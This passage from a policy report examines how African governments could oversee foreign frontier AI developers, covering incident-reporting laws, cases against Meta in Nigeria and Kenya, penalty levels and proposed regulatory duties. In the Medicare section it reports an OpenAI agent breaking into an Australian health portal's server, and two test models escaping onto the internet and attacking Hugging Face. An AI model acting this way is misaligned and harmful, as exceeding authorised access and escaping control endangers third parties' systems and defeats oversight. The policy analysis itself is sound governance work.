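No African government is on these lists, and the rules for sharing reports help little. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, lets California's officials send a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. It also exempts the reports from California's public records law, so a ministry in Accra could not get one through a records request. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a duty to alert "appropriate authorities" to imminent dangers, which could in principle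 include a foreign police force. Otherwise, an African government would have to rely on the yearly summaries, without company names, that California is due to publish from 2027.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU with whom they have a confidentiality agreement. An African regulator would need such an agreement, and even then the Commission and member states could decide not to share.

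Information can flow more easily from African countries to US regulators than the other way. California must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, according to the bill text published by Sidley Austin, and New York must do the same. A Kenyan official could probably use either state's channel to report an incident in Nairobi, but neither state would be required to reply to Kenya.

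The legal definitions of an incident exclude most of what has gone wrong with AI in African clinics. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists what New York counts as a critical safety incident: a theft of weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. California's list is nearly the same. The 115 harmful AI replies that reviewers found in Penda Health's clinics would not qualify in either state. They would probably not count as serious incidents in Europe either, because no patient came to harm.

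Suppose instead that the child with meningitis in the earlier example had died after the Nairobi clinic followed the chatbot's advice. A single death from bad medical advice would not meet the American definitions. It could be a serious incident under European law, but Article 73 requires the report to go to the EU country where the incident happened, and this one happened in Kenya. Article 55 applies wherever the incident happens, so the developer might have to report the death to the AI Office, even if nobody had reported it to Kenya's health ministry.

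*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, predicts that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. It describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The offices that receive incident reports will hold the evidence about incidents, and officials in Abuja will have much less of it when they write policy.

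### Notices, remedies and whistleblowers

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing directly with certain AI systems, unless this is obvious, and to mark some generated content. A developer may well show the same notice worldwide, because one version of an app is cheaper to maintain than two, but it could remove the notice in Africa without breaking European law. Marks in generated content can still reach African users, since a video marked in Berlin may keep its mark when someone forwards it to Addis Ababa.

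Companies that build on a model have a similar problem. Article 53 of the EU AI Act entitles them to documentation of the model's abilities and limits, but the Act's definitions cover companies that supply the EU market. A Ghanaian firm that sells only in Ghana gets only the documentation the developer chooses to share.

The EU AI Act gives people outside the EU almost no remedies. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, but the Act covers only affected people located in the EU. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a European regulator, so a Kenyan could in principle use it, but only if the company had broken European law.

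Individuals cannot sue under New York's law, even in New York. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Mondaq, which describes the text before this year's amendments. California also leaves enforcement to its attorney general, so neither Africans nor Californians can sue under its law, but Californians have an official who can act for them. In November 2026 that official sued OpenAI over an attack by its models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's claim that poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable". If the case forces OpenAI to improve its security, people everywhere will benefit, but no African government could have decided to bring it.

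California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks when they report to American officials or within the company. The rules would not cover the Kenyans who labelled traumatic material for OpenAI through an outsourcing company. Europe's general whistleblower law protects a wider group of workers, but someone in Nairobi would struggle to enforce it against a local employer.

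### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia resembles African countries in that its people use frontier models heavily but it has no leading developer. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

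The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

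OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the breach. It took about 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to notify the government. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

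Under foreign frontier laws, Australia would probably not have been told about the Medicare breach any sooner. The breach killed and injured nobody, so it does not appear to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California reached the same conclusion about the more serious Hugging Face attack. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally had carried out that attack after escaping onto the open internet in July. It is also unclear whether European law would have covered the Medicare breach, since the harm was limited and the model was not on sale.

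OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording might well include the Medicare breach. But unless California also changed who receives incident reports, the report would still go to the California government, and the Australian government would have to wait for OpenAI or an American official to pass it on.

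The case weakens the argument that Africa can rely on foreign rules, because Australia depended on the developer to decide when to tell it. It also shows that a country can be harmed by a frontier model it doesn't use. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) relays the company's explanation that the model was internal-only and lacked the safeguards of its public products. Nobody had offered it in Australia, so a law that applied only to models on the Australian market would not have covered it.

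The Australian documents contain no evidence about whether African governments have suffered similar breaches without disclosing them. The case also does not show that a reporting duty would have solved the problem. If a 72-hour deadline had started on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard 26 days earlier, but the first 54 days would have passed as before. The government itself caused part of the later delay. A ministry in Lilongwe with nobody assigned to read security emails could lose more time than Services Australia did.

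Australia also had influence that few African states can count on. According to Xinhua, local media expected OpenAI's chief strategy officer to fly in for a parliamentary inquiry, and Albanese called the company constructive and open after the breach became public. OpenAI might cooperate with Malawi in the same way, but it has no obligation to.

### Harms that frontier tests do not look for

A developer could meet every foreign duty and still sell a model that does harm in Africa. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks, such as deception or help with weapons, from deployment risks, which arise between a system, the institution using it and the people it affects. A model can pass every frontier evaluation and still produce unsafe results elsewhere because, as Orembo puts it, "the relationships around it" have changed even though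 the model has not.

GPT-4o made a small error in Penda's Nairobi clinics, raising a false alarm about blood oxygen. Orembo cites a more serious error from a United Nations scientific panel, in which machine translation rendered antibiotics as insecticides. Frontier evaluations rarely catch such errors because they seldom include the languages concerned.

Orembo also argues that foreign rules assume working courts, funded data protection authorities and a press able to expose failures. A transparency report protects people in Sacramento because a journalist can read it and an attorney general can sue, but it has less effect in a country where neither is likely to happen.

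This is a strong argument against relying on foreign tests alone, but it also covers harms that frontier rules could not fix. Orembo's examples include credit scores that exclude informal workers, digital identity schemes that people cannot refuse and welfare systems with no right of appeal. Many such systems use no frontier model, and the remedy is a rule for the lender or the ministry. By contrast, the mistranslated antibiotic is a deployment problem that only better work on the model will fully solve, and the developer could test for the error and correct it for every user at once.

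At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, Costa Rica's science minister said that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about AI's risks. For testing models, though, African regulators lack people more than chips.

### What Kenya gets from the safety network

Kenya is the only African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study how to test advanced AI. It helped found the network in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mabonga reports in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* that members used the first meeting to work on fake content, testing foundation models and assessing the risks of advanced systems.

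Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* presents this as a seat at the "top table" and a model for the rest of the continent. Through membership, Kenyan officials know whom to call at other institutes and can argue for African languages when members design tests. In 2025, for instance, members jointly tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili.

Membership does not give Kenya a right to examine unreleased models. Each safety institute gets that access through its own voluntary arrangements with the companies, as Orembo explains. Kenya joined through its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, rather than a testing laboratory. In August 2025 Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa, and nearly a year later Orembo wrote that Kenya still needed the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

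Membership in the network does not bring early warning either. Australia is a member and has an actual institute, but the institute heard about the Medicare breach only nine days after OpenAI's email.

Early access matters most for models that are very good at finding flaws in software. Developers sometimes limit such a model at first to selected organisations, which use it to repair their own systems before attackers have anything similar. Neither Mabonga nor Opoku mentions this kind of access among the benefits of the network. Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic covers Claude and Claude Code, which are on general sale. It is unclear whether any African bank or telecoms company has a private arrangement with a developer for early access.

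Lacking access to restricted models is less serious for common software than for local software. If an American company uses one to find a flaw in a phone's operating system, people in Kisumu get the fix in the next update. But American companies are unlikely to check the Kenyan government's own tax or land registry websites. The Medicare portal was also built for one agency in one country, and the agent got into it within about an hour.

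### European law in Lagos

European law imposes obligations on some African companies, though it only partly protects African users. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines how the AI Act could affect banks and software firms in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. Its central example is a credit score that a company in Lagos produces and a European lender relies on. The company's staff and computers may all be in Nigeria, but Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU when their system's output is "used in the Union".

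If the Lagos company developed the system, it would probably be the provider. Credit scoring is generally high-risk regardless of how much compute the system uses, so the company could have to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and technical documents, design for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure.

Small differences in a firm's business change whether the Act applies and what duties it imposes. Fraud detection is not in the same high-risk category, so a Nairobi firm that sends fraud alerts to a European bank could fall under the Act with much lighter duties. If a bank in Johannesburg buys a scoring system from a German vendor and uses the results only in South Africa, the purchase alone does not bring the bank under the Act. Labeling training data in Kenya does not automatically make a company a provider.

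The Act does not say exactly when someone in Europe "uses" an output. A manager in Frankfurt might see Lagos credit scores on a dashboard shared across a banking group without acting on them. Okoro and Radeljić do not settle whether this counts as use, but they warn that a human review in Europe does not necessarily take the score outside the Act.

Contracts can require more than the Act does. A European bank may ask an African supplier for test results, audit rights, notice of changes and help with incidents, even if the law does not require the supplier to provide all of this. Contracts can also benefit African firms. A large Nigerian bank could insist that a European vendor report faults to it, a right that Article 73 does not give it.

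Two borrowers scored by the same system can therefore have different rights. Suppose the Lagos company scores one applicant for a lender in Lyon and another for a lender in Lagos. The applicant in Lyon could ask the lender to explain the score's role in its decision, while the applicant in Lagos would have to rely on Nigerian data protection law. The foreign rules would probably still bring the Lagos applicant some benefit, because the company is unlikely to build a separate, less accurate version for Nigeria.

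Foreign rules therefore impose costs on the company, which it would bear whether or not Nigeria passed its own law. The size of these costs is unknown. Okoro and Radeljić used public documents and hypothetical scenarios, without interviews or confidential contracts, and they do not report a case of European regulators acting against an African firm. They also treat most high-risk duties as applying since August 2026. The Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone many of these duties, so a company would need to check the date that applies to its own system.

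Okoro and Radeljić advise African regulators against copying the AI Act. They suggest identifying which existing rules on privacy, outsourcing and cybersecurity produce the evidence European customers want. If Nigeria's central bank then accepted the file a company had prepared for its customer in Lyon, borrowers in Lagos could get some of the same protection without the company doing the work twice.

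## What an African regulator can require of a foreign developer

African courts and regulators have already acted against foreign technology companies, most often Meta, but these cases have produced rulings more often than payments. Although the cases concern privacy, employment and competition rather than the safety of AI models, they are the best evidence of what happens when an African authority gives orders to a company whose managers and servers are on another continent.

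### Nigeria's cases against Meta

The largest case began with a 38-month investigation by Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator, the FCCPC, and its data regulator, the NDPC. In July 2024 the FCCPC imposed a $220 million penalty on Meta and WhatsApp for violations that included sharing Nigerians' data without permission and treating them worse than users elsewhere. According to an FCCPC statement (2025), a specialist tribunal upheld the penalty in April 2025, added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation and set aside one of the regulator's orders. The tribunal also confirmed that the FCCPC could act on privacy even though Nigeria has a separate data regulator. A country with no AI law might therefore be able to start with its competition law.

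Meta threatened to leave Nigeria over $290 million in fines, telling a court there that it "may be forced to effectively shut down the Facebook and Instagram services", according to Radio Generation's *Meta threatens Facebook, Instagram shutdown in Nigeria over $290m fines*. The fines came from three regulators, and the tribunal had upheld only the FCCPC's. Semafor's *Nigeria accuses Meta of pressure campaign over threat to cut off apps* (2025) reports that the government called the threat a pressure campaign. The payment deadline passed in June 2025, and two months later Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025) reported that Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were all still running.

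It is unclear whether Meta has paid any of the $220 million fine. In September 2026, more than two years after the order, the company was negotiating an out-of-court settlement, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

In February 2025 the NDPC ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million, get specific consent before using Nigerians' data for behavioural advertising, and stop sending the data abroad without approval. Meta sued, and the two sides settled that October. Under the confidential settlement, which allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026) compares with the original orders, the NDPC gave up the money and withdrew every order. Meta promised to use its "best endeavours" to meet duties that Nigerian law already imposed on it, and paid the NDPC's lawyers. The NDPC described this as correcting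 breaches rather than relying on fines, and kept the right to act on future violations. In June 2026 it launched a two-year training and awareness programme with Meta's support, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026).

Private claimants then won much of what the NDPC had dropped. On 25 September 2026, a Lagos judge held that Meta had unlawfully profiled six applicants for advertising, and that accepting the terms of service was not consent. Meta had argued that it was a Delaware company and disputed the Lagos address the applicants gave for it. The judge awarded $100,000, a thousandth of the general damages they had sought, and gave Meta eight weeks to show that its Nigerian operations comply with the law (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). Meta can appeal, and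 has already appealed a separate $25,000 award to the lawyer Femi Falana over a false video about his health, again disputing jurisdiction (Techpoint Africa, *Meta contests $25,000 Falana judgment, citing jurisdictional flaws*).

Nigeria's advertising regulator, ARCON, demanded 60 billion naira from Facebook Nigeria Operations Limited, Meta's local company, for showing advertisements that ARCON had not approved. A federal judge cancelled the demand on 18 June 2026, according to *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (Business Hallmark, 2026). The judge found that ARCON had not heard the company's defence and that only a court could punish the alleged offence. The judge also found no credible evidence that the Nigerian company owned, operated or controlled Facebook or Instagram, according to *Court Declares ARCON’s N60bn Fine Against Facebook Nigeria Illegal* (Soyele,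 2026).

The FCCPC had avoided all three mistakes. It had a statute that allowed penalties, it gave Meta years to respond, and it acted against the American companies themselves. The ARCON ruling shows that a local office is not automatically a legal representative, so a legislature that wants one has to create the role by statute. *Facebook Nigeria Vs Arcon's Judgement* (2026), a commentary in the trade publication Brand Times, raises the concern that the ruling leaves nobody in Nigeria answerable for the platforms. That goes too far, since the FCCPC and the Lagos applicants both won against the parent company.

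### Kenya and South Africa

Meta has argued for years that Kenyan courts cannot hear cases against it. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) covers three lawsuits. Daniel Motaung, who had reviewed Facebook content for the outsourcing company Sama, sued in May 2022 over working conditions. Another 183 moderators sued in 2023 over their dismissal. In the third case, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Meta of amplifying hate speech during the war in Tigray.

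Meta replied that it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland and did no business in Kenya. Motaung's lawyers argued that Meta offers its products to the Kenyan public for profit and earns advertising revenue there, and in February 2023 a judge refused to remove the company from his case. The Court of Appeal let both employment cases proceed in September 2024, and one judge reasoned that "carrying on business" must be interpreted with the digital world in mind, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. The High Court accepted jurisdiction over the Ethiopian case in April 2025.

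Winning on jurisdiction took so long that it did the petitioners little good. Motaung needed another ruling, in January 2024, before he could formally deliver the court papers to Meta abroad. allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026) reports that the employment court postponed its rulings in both moderators' cases in February 2026. The Ethiopian case, filed in December 2022, was due back in court on 12 November 2026. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the Kenyan government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. A frontier developer that promised Kenya jobs or a data centre might expect similar support.

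South Africa got money differently, through a Competition Commission inquiry into how digital platforms affect the news media. Google agreed to a support package worth R688 million, about $40 million. The commission announced this in November 2025 as a total over five years, although allAfrica's *Tinubu Directs FCCPC to Investigate Meta, Google, X, AI Platforms* (2026) describes it as a yearly payment. The inquiry worked partly because the commission could impose remedies without proving that Google had broken the law. It only had to find that a market was working badly, and Google preferred to negotiate the remedies. Google also has an office, advertisers and a large business to protect in South Africa.

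### What carries over to an AI developer

The Kenyan reasoning on jurisdiction should apply fairly well to foreign AI developers. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions to Kenyans offers a product and earns revenue in the country, whether or not it has an office in Nairobi. The argument for jurisdiction is weaker if the product is free and carries no advertising, and weaker still if the developer only supplies a model to a foreign software company that sells to Kenyans. The moderators' cases also differ in that they depended partly on people working in Nairobi.

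Collecting a penalty would be much harder. Meta sells advertising to Nigerian businesses and has a Nigerian company to protect, while an AI developer may receive its Nigerian income through foreign card networks and app stores. The regulator could not simply enforce its order in California either, because the state's law on recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines such as the FCCPC's $220 million. The law does cover damages, so the Lagos applicants' $100,000 might be enforceable there once the judgment is final.

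Evidence can also be hard to get. The FCCPC could compare WhatsApp's privacy policy with the European one, but it could not learn from outside the company whether a developer had tested a model's ability to attack computer systems, or what those tests found.

In July 2026 Nigeria's President Tinubu told the FCCPC to investigate complaints by Nigerian media organisations against Meta, Google, X and generative AI platforms. One question is whether AI developers trained models on Nigerian journalism without permission. The FCCPC says it presumes no wrongdoing. If it demands training records from a developer with no Nigerian office, the developer's response will show how far a competition regulator's authority extends in practice.

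### What the penalties are worth

The maximum penalties differ by a factor of thousands. The table shows each one for a hypothetical developer that earns $50 million a year in the relevant country or state and $20 billion worldwide.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Amount for this developer |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Data Protection Act | 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | about $39,000 |
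| Nigeria, digital economy bill | 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2% of Nigerian revenue | $1 million |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million at first |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $600 million |

Kenya's maximum penalty is too small to influence a frontier developer, and the "whichever is lower" wording keeps it from growing with the company. California's maximum is also small for such a company, but its attorney general is nearby and a lawsuit there attracts investors' attention. The FCCPC's $220 million penalty against Meta came from competition law, which has higher limits. A 2 per cent rule would have allowed that amount only if Meta earned $11 billion a year in Nigeria.

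Suppose that Nigeria requires the imaginary developer to test its chatbot in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, at a cost of $400,000 a year. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance of receiving the full $1 million fine, the expected cost of ignoring the rule is

0.25 × $1 million = $250,000,

which is less than the cost of testing. Judged by money alone, the developer would ignore the rule. With a maximum fine of more than $1.6 million, or 3.2 per cent of local revenue, complying would become cheaper.

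Whether the developer would leave Nigeria depends partly on how the fine compares with its profit there. If it makes a 20 per cent profit on its Nigerian revenue, leaving would cost it $10 million a year. A fine of $2 million would give it a reason to run the tests but not to leave. A fine on the European scale would be 60 times its yearly Nigerian profit, and a developer that expected to receive it might well leave. Nigeria could make its penalty effective by raising the percentage modestly and, above all, by enforcing the rule more reliably.

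For a free service with no Nigerian revenue, the maximum would fall to 10 million naira. An alternative is a minimum that rises with the number of users.

### Five duties for a country without developers

Most of the useful duties require little money or technical skill from the regulator, and other governments already impose versions of all of them.

| Duty | Cost to the regulator | Likely response of a large developer | Existing law |
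|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a local representative | a public register and part of one official's time | hire a local law firm | South Korea's AI Basic Act; EU AI Act, Article 54 |
| File compliance documents prepared for other governments | a few weeks of reading a year | file the public ones, resist sharing confidential ones | SB 53, for federal rules on incidents |
| Report incidents that affect residents | an inbox with staff on call | comply, but dispute what counts | Kenyan and Nigerian data laws, for breaches of personal data |
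| Accept safety terms in public contracts | lawyers' time for each contract | negotiate, and accept if the contract is valuable | US federal purchasing rules |
| Declare user numbers, with duties above a set number | yearly checks | report the lowest defensible number | EU Digital Services Act; South Korea's AI Basic Act |

#### A local representative

A representative gives the regulator someone to send an order to. If Kenyan law had required one, Motaung's lawyers could have delivered their papers to an address in Nairobi instead of spending much of a year getting permission to deliver them abroad.

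South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies with no Korean address to appoint a representative. A company counts as large if it meets any one of several tests, including worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million), 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of one million Korean users a day. If the representative breaks the law while carrying out its duties, the law treats the foreign company as having broken it. That rule avoids the difficulty that defeated ARCON in Lagos. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has said it will hold back fines for at least the first year, so it is too early to say how well the rule works against a company that refuses.

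The European representative must also check that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. If the developer is breaking the law, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. An African country could copy that last rule cheaply, and a resignation would alert an official who might otherwise miss the violation.

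The expense of appointing local representatives is trivial for a large developer. If a law firm charged $20,000 a year per country, representatives in all 54 African countries would cost about $1.1 million a year. The same bill could drive out a small foreign company, which is a good reason to copy South Korea's size tests. African start-ups would be unaffected because they already have a local address.

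A more serious objection is that a government could pressure the company by threatening its local representative. Officials seeking the names of protesters who had used a chatbot could threaten a lawyer in the capital far more easily than an engineer in San Francisco. The law should therefore place all fines on the company, rule out criminal liability for the representative's staff, and require a court order for any user's records.

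#### Documents prepared for other governments

A regulator with only two AI specialists can ask developers for the safety frameworks and test summaries they have already written for the EU or California. California's SB 53 uses a limited version of this approach, letting state officials accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own.

A developer has almost no reason to leave a market because it must send the regulator a file it already has. It may refuse to send confidential parts, such as details of how it protects a model's weights, and a regulator that cannot keep them secret should not ask for them. A ministry could begin by asking for the public documents and one additional page that lists the local languages the developer tested, the results and an emergency contact.

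This duty is weakest for a developer with no European or American filing, such as a Chinese company that sells in neither market. The law could let such a developer submit whatever it has given its own government, plus a list of the tests it has not done. A central bank could use this list to decide which models to keep out of lending, though the list would not prove that a model is safe.

#### Notice of incidents

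Data laws in Kenya and Nigeria already require organisations to report serious breaches of personal data within 72 hours of learning of them. A legislature could extend this duty to cases in which a model contributes to a death or serious injury in the country, or breaks into a computer system there. The rule should apply whether or not the model is on sale in the country, given Australia's experience with the Medicare portal.

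A developer often won't know when its model has contributed to harm. If a nurse in Kisumu follows bad advice from a product built on an American model, the developer may see only an anonymous question. The duty to report therefore has to begin with the clinic, which would tell the regulator and the product's supplier, and the supplier would tell the developer. To limit the burden on small clinics, the rule could cover only serious harm that has actually occurred and leave minor errors to researchers.

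The regulator must also be ready to receive the warning, so it should first pay for a monitored address and two people who take turns answering it. Developers would probably accept the duty in principle but dispute borderline cases, and a short list of examples in the regulations would prevent some of these disputes.

#### Conditions in public contracts

A government can set terms for a model it buys without passing a new AI law. It can require the developer to give notice before replacing the model, let the government test it in local languages, report incidents within three days, and agree not to train on government data without consent. A 2025 White House instruction already directs US agencies to include that last term in their AI contracts. If the developer breaks a term, the government can withhold payment without first getting a foreign court to act.

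Rwanda is better placed than most to try this, since any detailed contracts under its agreement with Anthropic could include such terms. Its bargaining power is limited, though, because some of what Anthropic supplies is free. A ministry can't withhold payment for donated licences, and a developer is unlikely to accept strict conditions on a gift. Governments also need to avoid terms that only a giant company can meet. If every bidder had to supply tests costing $400,000, a software firm in Kigali with a useful health product would lose to an American one. The ministry can instead require the developer of the underlying model to do the testing and ask the local firm only to pass on the results.

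These conditions protect people who use public services, but not those who use a chatbot privately.

#### User numbers in place of FLOP

A threshold based on users reflects whether a product matters in the country, which an African regulator can judge better than training compute. The EU's Digital Services Act takes this approach, applying its strictest duties to social networks and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. South Korea uses both measures. User numbers are one test for whether a foreign company must appoint a local representative, while safety duties start at 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

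A user threshold is hard to set because estimates of use differ so much. In Kenya, a threshold of a tenth of the population, about 5.7 million people, would fall between the survey-based estimate and Microsoft's, so it is unclear whether even ChatGPT would reach it. A threshold of one million would probably cover the most popular chatbot on either estimate. In a country the size of Rwanda, with about 14 million people, even 200,000 might be high. Developers would supply the counts, since only they have the account data. A regulator could roughly check these counts by asking telecoms companies how many phones in total connect to each service.

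A user threshold's main weakness is that popularity is a poor measure of danger. A homework app may have two million users and almost no serious risks, while a model that finds flaws in banking software may have 50 users. A user threshold would suit duties such as testing in local languages, providing complaint channels and appointing a representative. A country worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons should keep a second trigger for the most capable models. It could borrow the EU's threshold, or its list of models with systemic risk, without doing its own calculations.

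The user threshold could also cover local firms. A Nigerian company whose study app passed a million users would have to offer the same kind of complaint channel as OpenAI. That seems fair because the duty concerns serving the public, but the company should not have to test a model it did not build.

All five duties are weakest for downloaded open-weight models, because the regulator has no provider to contact and no count of users. It can still set rules for a bank or hospital that runs a copy, such as recording which version it uses and checking twice a year for reported faults. It can also place duties on a company that rents out access to the model. It has only the criminal law to use against an anonymous person who removes the safeguards and uses the model for fraud.

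### When a developer refuses, delays or leaves

Meta's conduct in Nigeria suggests that a threat to withdraw from a large market is often a bargaining position, but other cases show that it can be real. In August 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law. It brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after the American launch, and blamed the delay on European regulation.

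Delay is probably the greater danger for African countries. A developer can launch in Nigeria six months late without announcing anything, and few people would notice until local companies had fallen behind their competitors. The best protection is to set requirements that developers can meet after launch. A regulator could give them 90 days after passing the user threshold to appoint a representative and submit copies of existing documents, and a year to complete local-language tests. Only models bought for sensitive public services would need tests before launch.

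If a developer ignores every order, the regulator's last resort is to block its service, but a block may not survive a court challenge. Nigeria suspended Twitter for seven months from June 2021, after the company deleted a post by the president, and the West African regional court later ruled the suspension unlawful. In Kenya, a 2025 law let a state committee order internet companies to block websites without a judge's approval. The High Court struck down that power in July 2026 for violating freedom of expression, media freedom and freedom of religion, as allAfrica's *High Court Nullifies Sections of Cybercrimes Law Allowing Website Blocking* (2026) reports.

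Blocking a chatbot would also cut off the clinics and companies that depend on it, and many individuals could get around the block with a virtual private network. A regulator can first try narrower measures: publishing the developer's refusal to comply, barring it from public contracts and telling banks not to use its models for important decisions. With a court order, it might be able to redirect money that local companies owe the developer. If the law allows blocking at all, it should require a judge's approval, a time limit and evidence of serious danger to the public, and should never allow a block merely because the developer failed to file a form.

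### What pooling would solve, and who would pay

Few African states have Nigeria's bargaining power. The developer in the earlier example earns $1 million a year in a small country and would leave to avoid a $2 million compliance bill. If twenty such countries adopted one set of requirements, the same $2 million would let the developer keep $20 million of revenue. At a 20 per cent profit margin, it would make $4 million from the region before compliance costs and would probably stay.

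A regional body could also keep its members from duplicating work. One team could read each developer's documents, receive incident reports and pass warnings to every member. Testing is even better suited to sharing, because many languages are spoken in more than one country. Swahili tests designed in Dar es Salaam would be useful in Kenya, Uganda and eastern Congo, and Hausa tests would be useful in both Nigeria and Niger.

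African regulators already cooperate in this way in other fields. Since 2013, medicines regulators in Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia have assessed some applications together through the ZAZIBONA scheme, which other southern African countries later joined. Each country still makes its own final decision. COMESA, a trade bloc of 21 states that include Kenya, Egypt and Ethiopia, has a competition authority that reviews mergers across the bloc. Nigeria and South Africa, the continent's most valuable markets for a frontier developer, are not COMESA members, so an AI body with the same membership would have less influence than one that included them.

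Starting with a few willing countries looks more promising than waiting for the whole continent. African states adopted the treaty for a continental medicines agency in 2019, and the agency did not get its first director general until 2025. Under existing law, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa could agree to use the same incident form and share test results, and let others join later. A joint body that could impose fines would need a treaty or matching national laws, and national courts would still have to enforce its decisions.

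The budget could be small, at $1 million a year. Ten specialists at $70,000 each, including overheads, would cost $700,000. The other $300,000 would pay for people to write and judge questions in local languages and for some rented GPUs, which would be among the smallest expenses. Split equally among twenty countries, the total would be $50,000 each, roughly the cost of one or two senior officials.

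Governments would have to decide who pays even this modest sum. Member states are the natural funders, but many pay regional bodies late, and the African Union has long relied on foreign donors for much of its programme spending. A donor could cover the first few years, though the team might close if the donor's priorities changed. Voluntary money from developers is the worst option, because the team would be judging the companies that pay its salaries. The NDPC's programme with Meta, launched seven months after the commission dropped its orders against the company, shows how such ties can make a regulator look compromised.

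A compulsory levy would be safer. If frontier developers together earned $400 million a year in the participating countries, a rate of 0.25 per cent would raise the whole $1 million. The law would have to fix the rate in advance and require that the money go into a common fund, so that no company could reduce its contribution after an unwelcome test result. COMESA already helps fund its competition authority with fees from merging companies. The participating governments would still have to pay for the first year or two themselves, since they could not collect the levy until they had passed the laws and found out who owed it.
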